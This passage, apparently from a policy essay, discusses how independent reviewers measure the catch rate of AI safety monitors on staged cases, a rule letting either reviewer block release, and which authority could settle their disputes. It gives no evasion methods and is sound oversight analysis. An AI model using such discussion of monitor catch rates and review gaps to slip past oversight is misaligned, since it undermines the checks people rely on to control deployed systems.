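The reviewers could settle some disputes themselves. If one measured a catch rate of 85% and the other 70%, each could run the other's staged cases. If they got the same results on the same cases, they would know the disagreement was about which cases were realistic, which is a narrower question.

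If the reviewers and the company agreed that the catch rate was 80% but disagreed about whether that was safe enough, more testing would not help. The answer depends on how much risk other people should bear, and expertise in monitoring gives a reviewer no special right to decide that.

Under one possible rule, either reviewer's objection stops the release. With the two reviewers in the last example, this would stop 84% of releases with a serious gap, compared with 60% for one reviewer alone. But if each reviewer also wrongly objected to 10% of sound systems, the rule would stop 19% of them. A developer faces the same tradeoff when it lets any one monitor raise an alarm, except that a mistaken objection from a reviewer could delay a product for months. Few developers are likely to accept such a rule voluntarily.

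A public authority could decide instead. The European Commission comes closest to this role because it can appoint its own experts, but its job is to enforce the AI Act rather than to settle disputes between private reviewers. Neither the audit laws in Illinois and California nor the announced terms for METR, Apollo and Transluce specify who should choose between two auditors, so for now the developer decides which reviewer to believe.
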